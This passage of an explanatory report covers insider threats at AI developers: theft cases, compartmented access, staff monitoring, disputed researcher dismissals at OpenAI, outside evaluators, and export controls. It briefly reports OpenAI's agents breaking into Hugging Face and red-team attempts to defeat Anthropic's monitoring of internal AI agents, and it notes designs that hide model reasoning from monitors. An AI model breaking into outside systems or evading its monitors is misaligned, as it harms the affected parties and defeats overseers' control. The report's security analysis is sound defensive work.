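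The best-known cases involve staff who worked on the developer's premises. Ding had a desk at Google for more than four years, and the charge against Alfozan concerns a room in OpenAI's headquarters. A developer that brings everyone into the office will therefore still have an insider problem. Nobody in the table appears to have needed permission to work remotely to get access, and in the file cases the most important access came with the job.

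Ding's case also shows that a badge record is weak evidence of where a person is, because it records only that someone held a card to a reader. A company could make badge records more reliable by comparing each scan with the location of the employee's laptop or by requiring a fingerprint at the door. Google's system already made the laptop comparison in principle, so the harder part is making sure the alert works and someone acts on it.

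Signed statements were even less effective. Ding falsely stated that he had deleted all of Google's files, and Li and Samaneh Ghandali are accused of giving similar false assurances. Such a document may help the company in court, but an insider who has broken one agreement has little reason to respect another. In both Ding's and Li's cases, the company had a log of the transfers before it accepted the statement. Searching the employee's past year of uploads would have been a better response to either a suspicious transfer or a resignation.

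None of the cases involves stolen model weights. That may mean the controls on weights work, or that these people wanted something else. Ding needed designs for a business, and a hidden microphone can only pick up what people discuss. No court has found that any of these people worked for a foreign state, but foreign states do recruit employees of technology companies. In 2022 a court sentenced Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, to 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for information about the kingdom's critics.

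### Whether the cases show that offices are safer

One case can prove that an office employee is able to steal secrets, but comparing offices with homes requires rates of theft. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many staff with sensitive access work in each place, and developers do not publish those numbers.

Suppose that 80% of such staff work mainly in offices and that all four cases in the table involved office workers. If place of work made no difference, the chance that all four would be office workers would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. If remote workers were twice as likely to become insiders, the chance that any one case involved an office worker would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or two thirds, and the chance that all four did would be about 20%. The evidence would favour equal risk by only about two to one. If 95% of staff worked mainly in offices, the chances would be 81% with equal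 risk and 67% with doubled risk for remote workers, so the cases would barely distinguish between the two.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that each case can be classified. An attendance record would show Ding in the office on three days when he was in China. His employment record would list him as office staff for the almost five months he spent there the previous winter. Li's case cannot be classified from the published allegations.

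Known insider cases are unlikely to be typical, and Ding's is an extreme example. He advertised his experience with Google's system on stage in Beijing, under his own name. A more careful person might have kept quiet and never been prosecuted.

Courts handle copied files better than remembered ideas. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell staff about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the library's documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. The law is stricter than that, but remembered techniques are hard to trace. In the OpenAI case, Judge Lin wrote that accepting xAI's argument could expose employers to legal action whenever they asked candidates about past work. Lawsuits will therefore reveal few of the leaks that happen through conversation.

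All four cases are also in the federal courts of Northern California, where these companies have their main offices and much of their staff lives. A remote employee in another state or country would be more likely to face a different court or to be beyond the reach of US prosecutors.

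## Limiting what staff can see, and watching what they do

Linwei Ding could copy Google's chip designs because his job gave him access to them, and a rule about where he worked would not have changed that. A developer can reduce such losses by limiting what each employee can see and monitoring what they do with the material they can open.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting algorithmic insights is to use compartments, which limit information to named people. Compartments also limit what staff can remember and take to a new job, which most other controls can't do, because staff never see the techniques outside their own compartments.

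Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff and 20 valuable techniques, and each person has a 0.1% chance of coming under an attacker's control in a given year. If everyone can read everything, the chance that a particular technique leaks is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%, and the other 19 leak with it. If only 50 people can read about each technique and nobody belongs to two groups, that chance falls to about 5%. The chance that at least one technique leaks is still 63%, because 1,000 people each know about one, but such a leak would usually expose one technique instead of 20. The benefit shrinks when people belong to several groups, since an attacker who controls a research lead with access to all 20 techniques can steal them all.

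### Building a compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented company. One of its teams has found a training recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a new model needs. Dr Chen is on another team that is deciding which training data to prioritise, so she needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data.

The company first has to divide its information into compartments. It might separate the design of new models from the processing of training data, or current products from future research plans. Each file gets a sensitivity label, such as "restricted", and a tag that the operating system can read. Each compartment also gets a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents to someone who overhears it. In the example, the recipe belongs to ALPINE and the data team's work to SUMMIT.

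Labelling suits finished designs better than research in progress. A researcher may post a half-formed idea in a chat channel and discover three days later, after 40 colleagues have read it, that it halves the cost of training.

Next, the owner of the compartment lists the people who need the information. Additions and removals need documented approval, and the owner reviews the list regularly. People on the list also sign a confidentiality agreement that cites the codeword, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know the material was secret.

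Software then has to enforce the list. The code repository, document store and other connected systems check it before they open a file, so removing a name from the list ends that person's access to all of them. The check can also consider the employee's device and location. A company could let an ALPINE member open the recipe in the office but not in a hotel, which would be more precise than banning remote work for everybody.

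Dr Chen still needs her answer, so some information has to pass between the compartments. ALPINE's owner authorises a researcher to write a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques. The summary goes through a channel that logs the transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Other controls limit copying, printing and screenshots of tagged files.

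None of this software can control what staff say to each other. In an open-plan office, members of two compartments use the same coffee machine and walk past each other's whiteboards. A researcher at home is at least out of earshot of the other teams, so in this respect remote work keeps compartments separate better than office work does.

Finally, the company has to remove access when people no longer need it. This is simpler when an employee leaves, because there is a clear date for closing accounts, collecting devices and confirming that the employee has deleted company data from personal accounts. Internal moves are easier to overlook, since the person still works there and few people complain about having too much access.

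Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, said that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email, and that it had not done so (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Access that expires unless a manager renews it would end even if nobody acted on such a request.

### From custom to encryption

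RAND's insight security levels apply these steps with increasing strictness. The table follows Dr Chen's question through four of the levels.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker with her account can read |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe | The recipe and other teams' work |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and anything colleagues have sent her |
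| ISL3 | ALPINE's owner authorises a logged summary | SUMMIT files and the summary, with alerts if the attacker requests more from other compartments |
| ISL4 | Two ALPINE members approve a summary that carries a mark unique to her copy | SUMMIT files and the summary, which investigators can trace if it leaks |

ISL2 relies on managers' judgement and on a culture in which staff have to justify wider sharing. It costs little, but it fails whenever a busy team lead sends the whole recipe because that is quicker than writing a summary. ISL3 replaces much of that judgement with access lists and software. Its remaining weakness is that an administrator of the storage system may be able to change the list or read the files directly.

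ISL4 deals with this by encrypting each compartment with its own keys and, where feasible, managing those keys in a separate system. Someone who controls the storage then sees only encrypted data, and stealing SUMMIT's keys does not unlock ALPINE. ALPINE's members still need to open its files, so an attacker who controls a member's laptop can read whatever that member opens.

The operating system also tracks copies at ISL4. If Dr Chen pastes part of the summary into a new document, the system gives that document the same export restrictions. The system can't track the information if she reads the passage and later explains the idea in her own words.

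Brass-Gershovich and colleagues overstate the protection in their own example when they conclude that an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server at this level would learn nothing about ALPINE. The summary is on those servers, and a rival that already knows roughly how the recipe works may find it valuable to learn how the recipe's efficiency depends on data.

Two further ISL4 measures help find the source of a leak. A company can put a different hidden mark in each person's copy of a document, or vary a detail, such as one setting in a training recipe, from copy to copy, and see which version leaks. Someone who retells the contents won't pass on a hidden mark but may repeat a false setting. A false setting could also mislead an honest researcher, so the company has to choose a detail that its own staff won't rely on.

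The experts behind the report agreed strongly that protecting insights requires compartments. Their agreement is meaningful because they disagreed about much else. However, the example is invented, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of leaks with and without compartments.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI grew without strong internal limits on what staff could see, then tried to add them. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's shared code repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. NDTV, which carried the investigation, adds that OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. On RAND's scale, this resembles ISL1, where staff have secure accounts but face few barriers once they log in.

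OpenAI says the 2023 intruder reached only company-wide Slack channels. If so, details of GPT-4 were in channels that every employee could read, and an intruder could have read them by taking over any employee's Slack account.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about his concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the intrusion. Nothing in the public account of the intrusion links it to China, so the title is a provocation rather than a finding. But China would need only one recruited employee or one stolen account to do what he feared, and OpenAI's internal openness made either more useful to it.

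In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The article relied on a report by the news site The Information, and it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. The case shows that OpenAI was investigating its own staff by then, but not whether the allegations were true.

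In 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* summarised a TechCrunch report on tighter rules at OpenAI. According to the report, only staff with prior approval could discuss the o1 model in shared office areas while OpenAI was developing it. OpenAI had also reportedly moved proprietary technology to offline systems, added fingerprint checks to its offices and required specific approval for external network connections. OpenAI did not respond to TechRadar's questions, so these details are second-hand.

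The rule about o1 is the most interesting of these measures because it covers speech, which software cannot. It depends on colleagues knowing who is on the list and being willing to stop talking when someone who isn't on it joins them.

TechRadar linked the changes to DeepSeek's release of a competing model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reportedly copied OpenAI's technology through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Compartments would do almost nothing to prevent distillation, since anyone using the product can collect its answers, but they would protect research that rivals can't infer from those answers.

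Despite the new rules, researchers from Hacktron reached OpenAI's main code repository through an employee's account in July 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that independent security researchers had found flaws that let them view employees' internal communications. Hacktron's Mohan Pedhapati asked why OpenAI was using Slack for such important work. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported, but recognised "a need to move faster".

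Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, led the move of production engineers to security work that August. According to NDTV, OpenAI tells its critics that it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the shared repository.

This reply and the former practice described to Reuters can both be accurate. The company may have restricted access to its most valuable work while leaving a lot of useful research in shared places. The reply also covers only "much of" its most sensitive work, and the size of the remainder is unknown. Outsiders would learn more from the number of people who can open each separate repository, since one that 1,500 people can read does little to limit access.

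### When an AI tool can read everything

The size and complexity of shared repositories used to give them some accidental protection. People familiar with OpenAI's repository told Reuters that its complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through it. A person who spent one minute on each file in a repository of a million files would need almost 16,700 hours, or about eight working years. If 100 agents split the files and spent ten seconds on each, they would finish in about 28 hours.

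Honest employees can also get past a compartment by accident. A typical internal assistant indexes the company's documents in advance and answers questions using the relevant passages. It may have its own account with access to almost everything. If it doesn't check what the person asking is allowed to see, Dr Chen could ask how data affects the ALPINE recipe and get an answer based on files she cannot open herself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security specialists at leading AI companies consider this a growing concern.

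The basic remedy is for the assistant to search with the permissions of the person asking, and to check those permissions each time. As soon as someone loses access to a file, the assistant should stop using it to answer them, even if it had already indexed the file.

That does not prevent the assistant from combining many harmless facts into a sensitive one. The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Calendars, travel notes and meeting papers may each be safe to share widely, but few companies would share a list of who will be in which room. The assistant can also help the security team by recording every question in a single log, where a product engineer's repeated questions about executives' travel are easier to notice than they would be across a dozen separate systems.

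Training an assistant on internal documents creates a harder problem, because the information becomes part of the model's weights and the company can't remove one person's access to it as it could with a file. At ISL2, a developer therefore reviews any use of insights as training data and keeps the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the documents. With strict compartments, each compartment could need its own assistant. ISL4 also bans coding assistants that send sensitive work to an outside supplier. A developer that builds its own models can comply more easily than most companies if it runs the assistant inside the protected environment.

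### Baselines, alerts and false alarms

Compartments don't stop their own members from misusing what is inside, so developers also monitor behaviour. Monitoring software records a baseline of normal activity for each account, such as the files a researcher usually opens, the hours they work and how much data they move. It then alerts the security team to large departures from that baseline, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a new route into a compartment.

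This approach could have helped catch Ding. His copying method got past Google's upload monitoring, but nearly 600 files in three batches might still have stood out against his activity over the previous three years at the company. A slower thief is harder to catch because, if the baseline updates itself, copying ten files a week will eventually look normal.

Researchers' use of computer systems is also irregular. A person who joins a new project opens unfamiliar files and moves large amounts of data, often late at night before a deadline. AI agents make this activity even less regular, because an agent using an honest researcher's account may now read thousands of files while the researcher is asleep.

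Malicious insiders are rare, so even a very accurate test for them would mostly flag honest people. If 5 of a developer's 5,000 staff were malicious, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 50 honest people and 4 or 5 malicious ones.

| | Number of staff | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actors | 5 | 4.5 on average |
| Honest staff | 4,995 | About 50 |

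The test produces about 50 false alarms for every 4 or 5 true ones, so a flagged employee has about an 8% chance of being a bad actor (4.5 / 54.5). If the company runs the test monthly, it will get about 600 false alarms a year. If the errors fall at random each month, about 11% of honest staff would be flagged at least once in that year (1 − 0.99^12).

As with checks on job applicants, a second, unrelated test would remove most of the false alarms, but unrelated tests are hard to find. A researcher who has just joined a new project might trigger the file, data and working-hours alerts in the same week, all for the same innocent reason.

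The rates in this example are assumptions, and a real developer would struggle to measure the 90%, because it would have to know about the insiders it missed. The calculation still shows how the company should respond to an alert. If an analyst spends two hours on each of the 55 alerts, the total is 110 hours, which is little time to spend on finding four thieves. If the company instead suspends everyone it flags, it punishes about 11 honest people for each thief.

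RAND's benchmark also includes checks that don't depend on a baseline. ISL3 adds random inspections of desks and devices. ISL4 requires people in powerful technical roles to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a colleague temporarily does their job and may notice something odd. These checks can catch someone who steals gradually, and they cast less suspicion on individuals because everyone in the role goes through them.

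Monitoring becomes much more intrusive at ISL4, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a programme that combines building-entry logs with information about travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications. A security team with all of this could see that an employee downloaded files the day before an unexplained trip. It could also learn that someone is ill, looking for another job or talking to a union.

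How much a developer may monitor its staff depends on where they work. US federal law generally lets employers monitor their own systems, especially when staff have consented. New York requires written notice, and California gives employees at larger companies the right to know what personal data their employer collects and why.

European rules are stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. An employee's consent rarely counts as a legal basis, because staff can't easily refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights treated it as important whether an employer monitoring messages had given advance notice and whether it could have used less intrusive methods. In Germany, a company with an elected works council must give it a say before introducing technology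 that can monitor staff behaviour.

A developer may therefore be unable to apply the full ISL4 programme to a researcher in Munich, even if they have the same access as a colleague in San Francisco. Monitoring is more delicate when staff work from home, because it can also capture a spouse's voice or a family's routine. Compartments raise fewer of these problems, because limiting what people can open requires less information about them than watching everything they do.

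### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Secrecy rules can conflict with the need for outside scrutiny, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows. It followed a disagreement about model design. Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

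On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company opened a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

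OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said the company forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not publicly identified the information it believes they mishandled.

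The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to their open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, while METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He says that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

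Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, through the permission she had asked it to remove. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and did not share it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its exact complaint is unclear.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the letter in which all three deny being The Information's source and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to the publication.

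The two accounts agree that some contact with an outsider took place on an app the company had not approved. They differ on whether the researchers' permission covered that contact and whether it included anything confidential. The messages might have settled the second point, but they were set to disappear. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone later steals a phone. They also prevent an employer from checking what an employee disclosed, and leave an innocent employee without proof. On the public evidence, neither side has shown that its account is right.

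The dispute may still affect security, whoever is right. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible, and it could discourage staff from reporting their own errors. A security team needs to know when an employee has opened a malicious email, and employees are less likely to report it if they believe they could be dismissed for doing so.

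Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff deal with auditors. These rules could go in the list that defines a compartment, which would name the outsiders staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the approved channel. Investigators could later check what an employee did against a written permission, instead of relying on conflicting memories of what a manager allowed.

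### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic tried a more formal arrangement that October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

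Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the risks of misaligned models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, or internal design. The arrangement resembles a compartment, with named members, managed devices and defined limits. It also gives staff the sort of permission that was in dispute at OpenAI.

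METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the information. This is a sensible compromise, because readers learn that something is missing and what an informed outsider thinks of the reason. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

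Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

Admitting six more people adds little risk of theft if they are as trustworthy as employees. If each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of being compromised, adding six people to a group of 50 raises the chance that at least one is compromised from about 4.9% to 5.4%. A less obvious risk is that an evaluator could unintentionally carry an idea from one developer to another, since METR also works with Anthropic's rivals. Separate METR teams for each developer would reduce that risk.

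The most serious limit on METR's work is that its staff cannot see the model's architecture. Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that such details have a high risk of leaking, and someone can indeed pass on a compact design idea in a sentence. But the three OpenAI researchers were concerned that some new architectures make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's design can still test how it behaves, but may miss a reason to distrust the test. Anthropic could show the architecture to one or two METR staff under stricter publication rules, so that fewer people could leak it than if all six saw it.

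Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The day-to-day work is similar, but the authority behind it differs because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which banks can't do with their regulators. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the evaluators' independence.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. During the Hugging Face investigation, its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, and METR conducted only a limited inquiry. OpenAI later ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times.

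Outside evaluators can also test the monitoring. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. A developer could commission a similar test of how it monitors its human staff, by asking a trusted employee to copy harmless marked files out of a compartment and timing how long the security team takes to notice.

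## Offices, employees and travel across borders

German law restricts how closely an AI developer can monitor a researcher in Munich, who may have the same permissions as a colleague in San Francisco. A foreign government can compel staff to help it, search their laptops at the airport or pressure their families. The developer's own government may also treat a conversation with a foreign colleague as an export, even if both people are in the same room in California.

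### Where the research offices are

Most of the leading Western developers do research in several countries. Google DeepMind is based in London but has many researchers in California. Meta has run an AI laboratory in Paris since 2015. OpenAI announced a Zurich office in December 2024 and hired three Google DeepMind researchers to start it. About six months later all three left for Meta, taking their knowledge of OpenAI's work with them.

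Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives San Francisco as the company's main address. According to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), the filing also mentions operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, and offices in Europe and Asia-Pacific. This description does not separate research offices from sales offices. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but there appears to be no public breakdown by country.

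Anthropic warns investors that someone could get a job there under a false identity to reach its data, and that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in this part of a filing, so the warnings don't show how often either happens. OpenAI's filing can't be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and no public version seems to have followed.

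No developer appears to have said publicly whether staff abroad get the same access as staff at headquarters. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut its foreign employees off from its two newest models, so at least some of them could presumably use those models before then. But letting employees use a model requires much less trust than letting them read its weights, and Anthropic may restrict the weights to a few countries without saying so.

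A research office can't do much with greatly reduced access, since a Zurich team that works on training needs the training cluster. The developer can still withhold some permissions from that team. It might let them start jobs that read the weights, but allow only people in the United States to approve those jobs or edit the access rules.

### What a foreign government can demand

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. An engineer in Beijing could therefore be legally required to hand over anything they can access, and be barred from telling their employer. It is less clear how far the law binds Chinese citizens who live abroad.

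Friendly governments can also compel companies to cooperate. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into customers' encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. The order concerned customers' data, and there is no sign that Britain has tried to get model weights this way. But a developer with a London office can't rule out a secret demand from an ally.

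A legal demand can only obtain what its recipient is able to hand over. If an engineer in London needs approval from San Francisco to export weights, a British order against the engineer is not enough to obtain them. Two-party authorisation therefore protects better against legal compulsion when the two people live in different countries, but it is also slower. San Francisco is usually eight hours behind London, so a request made at 9 a.m. in London would wait until 5 p.m. for a colleague who starts work at 9 a.m.

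An office in a safe country doesn't protect a researcher whose parents live in a dangerous one. A threat to a parent's job or pension puts the same pressure on a researcher in San Francisco as on one in Shanghai. The developer can make it easier for staff to report threats, and can reduce the harm by limiting what one frightened person can do alone, for example by requiring a second person's approval. A second approver can't protect an algorithmic insight that the researcher already knows.

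### Travelling with a laptop

People have weaker protection against searches at a border than at home. US border officers searched about 47,000 travellers' devices in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly one for every 9,000 arrivals. That average is a poor guide to the risk for a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service has already picked out. In 2013 British police held David Miranda, the partner of a journalist reporting on leaked American intelligence files, for nearly nine hours at Heathrow Airport and took his laptop, phone and storage drives.

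The usual precaution is a loan laptop that holds no sensitive files and can't connect to the training cluster. The company inspects or destroys it after the trip. A border officer who demands the password then gets very little, so the traveller has little reason to refuse. Preparation takes a few hours, and the researcher can't work on the cluster while away.

A company can also limit network access by country, as Google did for staff travelling to China, but Linwei Ding's trips showed that such limits work only if the company knows where the employee is. They also don't stop a traveller from talking, so they protect model weights better than research insights.

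### Microsoft's escorted engineers

Microsoft's support for the US Defense Department's cloud systems shows what can go wrong when a company tries to use foreign engineers' expertise without giving them access to sensitive systems. The news organisation ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that engineers in China had helped to maintain the department's systems for nearly a decade. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Microsoft met that rule by putting an American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, between the engineer and the system.

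If a firewall needed an update, an engineer in China would open a request, and an American escort in the United States would accept it. The two would then meet on a video call, where the engineer sent the commands and the escort copied them into the government's system, without the engineer ever logging in.

Many escorts could not judge the commands. Some were former soldiers with little experience of software, and one contractor advertised the work at rates starting at $18 an hour. An engineer could have given a harmful program an innocent name, and the escort might well have pasted it in. Microsoft said that escorts received training and it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests.

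The escorts probably lacked skill more than time. ProPublica described a team of about 50 escorts that handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. If the total was 500, each escort handled about ten a month. A smaller team of skilled engineers could have checked the commands properly, but it would have cost far more, and few skilled engineers are willing to spend the day copying other people's commands.

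Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems within days of the report. Congress later banned people in China and several other countries from such access. There is no public evidence that anyone used the arrangement to spy, but an escort who couldn't recognise a harmful command would have been unlikely to report one.

An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. A rule that a San Francisco colleague must approve every job from a foreign office protects the developer only if that colleague reads and understands the code. AI models can now review commands much faster than a human escort could, which makes an arrangement like Microsoft's safer than it was in 2025. But an attacker would then try to write code that the reviewing model misjudges.

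### Deemed exports

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country of nationality. Showing the person a design on a screen or describing it aloud can count as a release. If the technology needs a licence to go to India, the employer needs that licence before sharing the technology with an Indian engineer in San Francisco.

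The regulations count permanent residents and certain refugees as US persons. The result depends on both nationality and place:

| Who sees the controlled technology | Where | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | San Francisco | No export |
| French citizen on a work visa | San Francisco | Deemed export to France |
| French citizen | Paris | Export to France |
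| Chinese citizen | Paris | Export to France and deemed re-export to China |

These categories fit insider risk poorly. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, is a permanent resident, so the deemed-export rules would have treated him like an American. The rules are also based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone who was born in Shanghai and became Canadian counts as Canadian, even if their parents still live in Shanghai, where the Chinese authorities could threaten them.

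The rules apply only to controlled technology, and sharing ordinary machine-learning know-how mostly requires no licence. But a model can produce controlled information on request. Before a release, staff test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and a dangerous answer may contain information that a foreign colleague is not legally allowed to see. Just Security recommends that developers log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. A record of opened files would not capture this information, because it was in no file until the model wrote it.

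When a role requires a licence, the employer applies for one named person, includes a résumé, and must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let citizens of partner countries work with some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese citizens. US policy is to refuse Chinese citizens licences for military technology, which falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A developer may therefore have to exclude Chinese staff from some weapons-related tests while letting them use the same model for other work.

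### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The two were versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to fewer users, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

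The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose chief executive told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). None of these accounts gives misconduct by an Anthropic employee as a reason for the order.

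Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without the technique. The company had an incentive to play the problem down, but it also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, which makes the official case hard to assess.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers. A developer knows much more about its employees than about its customers, because it has to check its employees' right to work. Even so, blocking an employee's account may not be enough. National Law Review warns that a foreign employee can use a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent that sends it requests in the background. The company would have to find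 every such tool.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this letter did not cover Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore apparently use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5.

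The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter of that date also removed the licence requirement for deemed exports and deemed re-exports. Foreign employees had lacked authorised access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days.

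Bringing staff into the office would not have helped, because the order applied to a British engineer in a San Francisco office as well as to one in London. Just Security also notes that the settlement covered only these two models, so the government could do the same to any developer's next model.

### The legal position on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. At the end of June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

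On that date, no general rule on exporting weights was being applied, but the Commerce Department had shown that it was willing to restrict a single company's models by letter. A developer can legally set up a team in Zurich, for example, and then learn at short notice that half the team needs licences.

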